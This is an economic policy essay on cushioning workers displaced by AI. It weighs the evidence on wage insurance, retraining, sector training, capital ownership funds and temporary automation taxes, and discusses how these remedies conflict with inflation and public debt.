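Wage insurance is better suited to displacement, since it pays people for taking a different job. The American version was for workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to imports. It paid half the gap between the old and new wage for up to two years, so someone who went from $48,000 to $40,000 received $4,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those just over 50 with those just under. To remove the effect of disability benefits, which also become easier to get at 50, they subtracted the difference between the same age groups among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had refused.

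Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. Over four years, they earned about $18,000 more than workers just too young for the scheme, who earned about $69,000 in total. The effect on employment had disappeared by the end of the fourth year, and the scheme didn't lead more people to change industries or move.

Wage insurance also more than paid for itself. It cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, and the government saved about $10,800 through lower benefits and higher taxes. Even if half the jobs came at the expense of other jobseekers, the saving would be about $5,400, which still covers the cost. But Hyman and colleagues warn that employers and workers would probably behave differently if millions of people were eligible. The government would also need to cap payments. Otherwise, CitriniResearch's fictional product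 manager, whose salary falls from $180,000 to $45,000, would receive $67,500 a year, more than her new job pays. The American scheme never paid anyone more than $12,000 in total.

### Retraining and ownership take years

Many of the AI bills in Congress focus on worker training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Training is a natural response to displacement, but it is slow and hard to expand.

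The best evidence on displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme that included wage insurance. Its main benefits were up to two years of training and longer unemployment insurance. Some officials who decided applications were more lenient than others, so whether similar workers got help depended partly on luck. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used this variation to study about 300,000 workers. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 of income at first but had earned about $50,000 more than the others after ten years.

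By then the yearly gain had shrunk to nothing. Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date, which could happen even faster with AI. Two years of training and benefits cost about $50,000 per worker, and he estimates a return of 0 to 9 percent a year. A 2012 evaluation found little benefit, but many of the trainees it followed finished their courses during a deep recession. Congress let the programme lapse for newly laid-off workers in 2022.

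Training has done better when it prepared people for jobs that local employers wanted to fill. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2021), Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed four randomised trials of such programmes, with 6,465 participants. Earnings rose by 14 to 38 percent in the year after training. In the three trials with longer follow-ups, earnings were still 12 to 34 percent higher after five to eleven years. The gains came mostly from better-paid jobs rather than from a faster return to work.

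The programmes chose applicants who seemed motivated and had basic reading and maths, and they mainly served low-income people without degrees, so a 50-year-old bookkeeper might benefit much less. Two of the most successful programmes, Per Scholas and Year Up, trained people largely for IT jobs, and AI can now do part of the work in many of those jobs. The budget example has 8.5 million extra unemployed people, about 1,300 times as many as took part in all four trials. Local employers may not have enough jobs for everyone trained on that scale, since a city's hospitals can hire 500 new nursing assistants but probably not 50,000.

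| Measure | How researchers tested it | Main effect | With several times the usual claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-time work | Compared Italian firms under different eligibility rules (Giupponi and colleagues) | €1.07 of public cost per €1 paid | Paid over 16% of working-age people in 2020 |
| Wage insurance | Compared workers just over and under 50 (Hyman and colleagues) | Employment up 8–17 points for two years | Payments could probably expand, effect on jobs unknown |
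| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Compared lenient and strict officials (Hyman) | $50,000 more over ten years, then no further gain | Would run short of places and teachers |
| Sector training | Four randomised trials (Katz and colleagues) | Earnings up 12–34% after five years or more | Would run short of vacancies |

Retraining keeps people out of work for a while, whereas wage insurance rewards them for taking a job quickly. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that in Virginia the two may lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run. Wage insurance therefore seems better for a 55-year-old, while a 25-year-old has decades to use new skills, if those skills last.

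Helping workers move is most useful when job losses are concentrated in particular places. In counties with high unemployment, Hyman found that trade assistance made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. If AI displaces office workers in every city at once, fewer places will offer them better job prospects.

Wider ownership of capital would let people who lose wages share in the profits from AI, but it is the slowest measure. A public fund that paid out 4 percent a year would need about $7 trillion to cover the $276 billion in the budget example. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, holds roughly $2 trillion after three decades of saving oil revenue. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its own oil fund since 1982, and the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that this did not reduce overall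 employment. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so their finding is weak evidence about the effects of an income people could live on. A fund full of AI shares would also lose value in an investment bust, just when the government needed the money.

### Would it help to slow adoption?

Governments could also give workers more time to adjust by temporarily taxing automation. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) calculate the best such tax on automating routine jobs, such as data entry, in the United States. Only 2.7 percent of workers left these jobs each year, and their incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000. In the model, the best tax is 7.5 to 10 percent for the first ten years and is then phased out. With the tax, these workers' welfare rises by up to 1 percent instead of falling by 1 to 3 percent.

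Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from making the technology improve more slowly. Suppose a worker does a job for $100. A machine that does it for $95 would cost about $102 after a 7.5 percent tax, so the worker stays and society loses only a $5 saving. A machine that does it for $40 would cost $43, so the firm buys it anyway and the government collects $3. The tax mostly stops automation that would save little, whereas slower progress would also delay the $40 machine.

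Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to tax automation that doesn't depend on wanting to redistribute income. Suppose automating a task this year costs workers $100 in wages now and brings them $106 in higher wages next year. That is a good trade at the 4 percent rate at which a firm can borrow, but a displaced worker who can borrow only at 20 percent, on a credit card, would need $120 next year to make up for the loss. Firms ignore this, so they automate too early. In the model, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent and disappears after 25 years. The tax lengthens the time until automation is half complete from 16 to 22 years.

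The tax brings a modest overall gain of 0.2 percent. Displaced workers gain 0.8 percent, but other workers lose 0.19 percent and future generations lose 0.08 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall gain at 4 percent, so the size of the benefit depends on details of the model. Giving each displaced worker about $20,000 would help them as much as the tax. Paying that to a fifth of the US labour force would cost $680 billion, or about 2 percent of one year's GDP. Beraja and Zorzi consider such payments expensive, and they would far exceed the old trade-assistance budget, but they don't look impossible next to the cost of half pay.

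A tax on AI would also be hard to apply, because the same chatbot can replace one worker and help another. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, find that the United States already taxes labour too heavily compared with capital, and that the best tax rates would raise employment by about 4 percent. Removing that bias seems a better first step than a new tax. By contrast, *Optimal Taxes and Basic Income During an Episode of Automation* concludes that workers themselves would prefer lower taxes on capital during the transition, though they would gain only 0.7 percent.

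Delaying AI would also be expensive. If AI would raise US output by 5 percent over ten years, as Georgieva expects for the world, delaying all of it by two years would lose output worth 10 percent of a year's GDP, or $3.2 trillion. Half pay throughout the transition would cost less, and that money would still go to people who could spend it. A temporary tax should cost much less than a general delay, but any slowdown could also postpone medical advances that are hard to value in dollars.

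If the United States taxes automation and other countries don't, foreign rivals can undercut American exporters, and workers may lose their jobs to trade instead of machines. Software and call centres are especially easy to move abroad. Hospitals and schools face little foreign competition, so slower adoption is more realistic there. Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* found that better retraining allows faster adoption, which makes retraining less exposed to this problem.

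### Where the remedies conflict

Rescuing investors does not help displaced workers. In an investment bust, a government may have to support banks so that ordinary businesses can still borrow, which protects jobs, but this reason does not extend to supporting AI companies' shareholders. In a slump caused by AI displacing workers, those companies may be highly profitable, so a policy that raises share prices mostly helps people who are already gaining from AI.

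Taxes on the industry would work better in some slumps than in others. Senator Ron Wyden, who introduced the October bill on unemployment benefits, also wants an excise tax on data centres, according to *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026). *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) collects endorsements for a bill that would tax big technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net. Such taxes bring in the most when AI thrives, so they suit a slump caused by AI displacing workers. In an investment bust, they would raise little just as unemployment grew, and they would discourage any remaining construction.

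Inflation can rule out the quickest remedies, such as cutting interest rates or sending households cheques. The IMF's October 2026 forecasts assume that oil averages $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027, compared with roughly $70 in 2025. Expensive oil raises prices and leaves households with less to spend on other things, but using either remedy to help them risks making inflation worse. A severe bust would partly remove that risk, since falling demand usually makes oil cheaper, but a displacement that built up slowly might not.

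Public debt limits the slower remedies. The US government runs a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP even when unemployment is low, and it owes investors about a year's GDP. If investors demanded one percentage point more in interest, the government would eventually pay an extra 1 percent of GDP every year, slightly more than the cost of giving 8.5 million people half their pay. Investors often buy government bonds when shares crash, so borrowing may stay cheap in an investment bust. They could be less willing to lend during a long displacement of workers, when benefit payments would rise each year and taxes on wages would bring in less.
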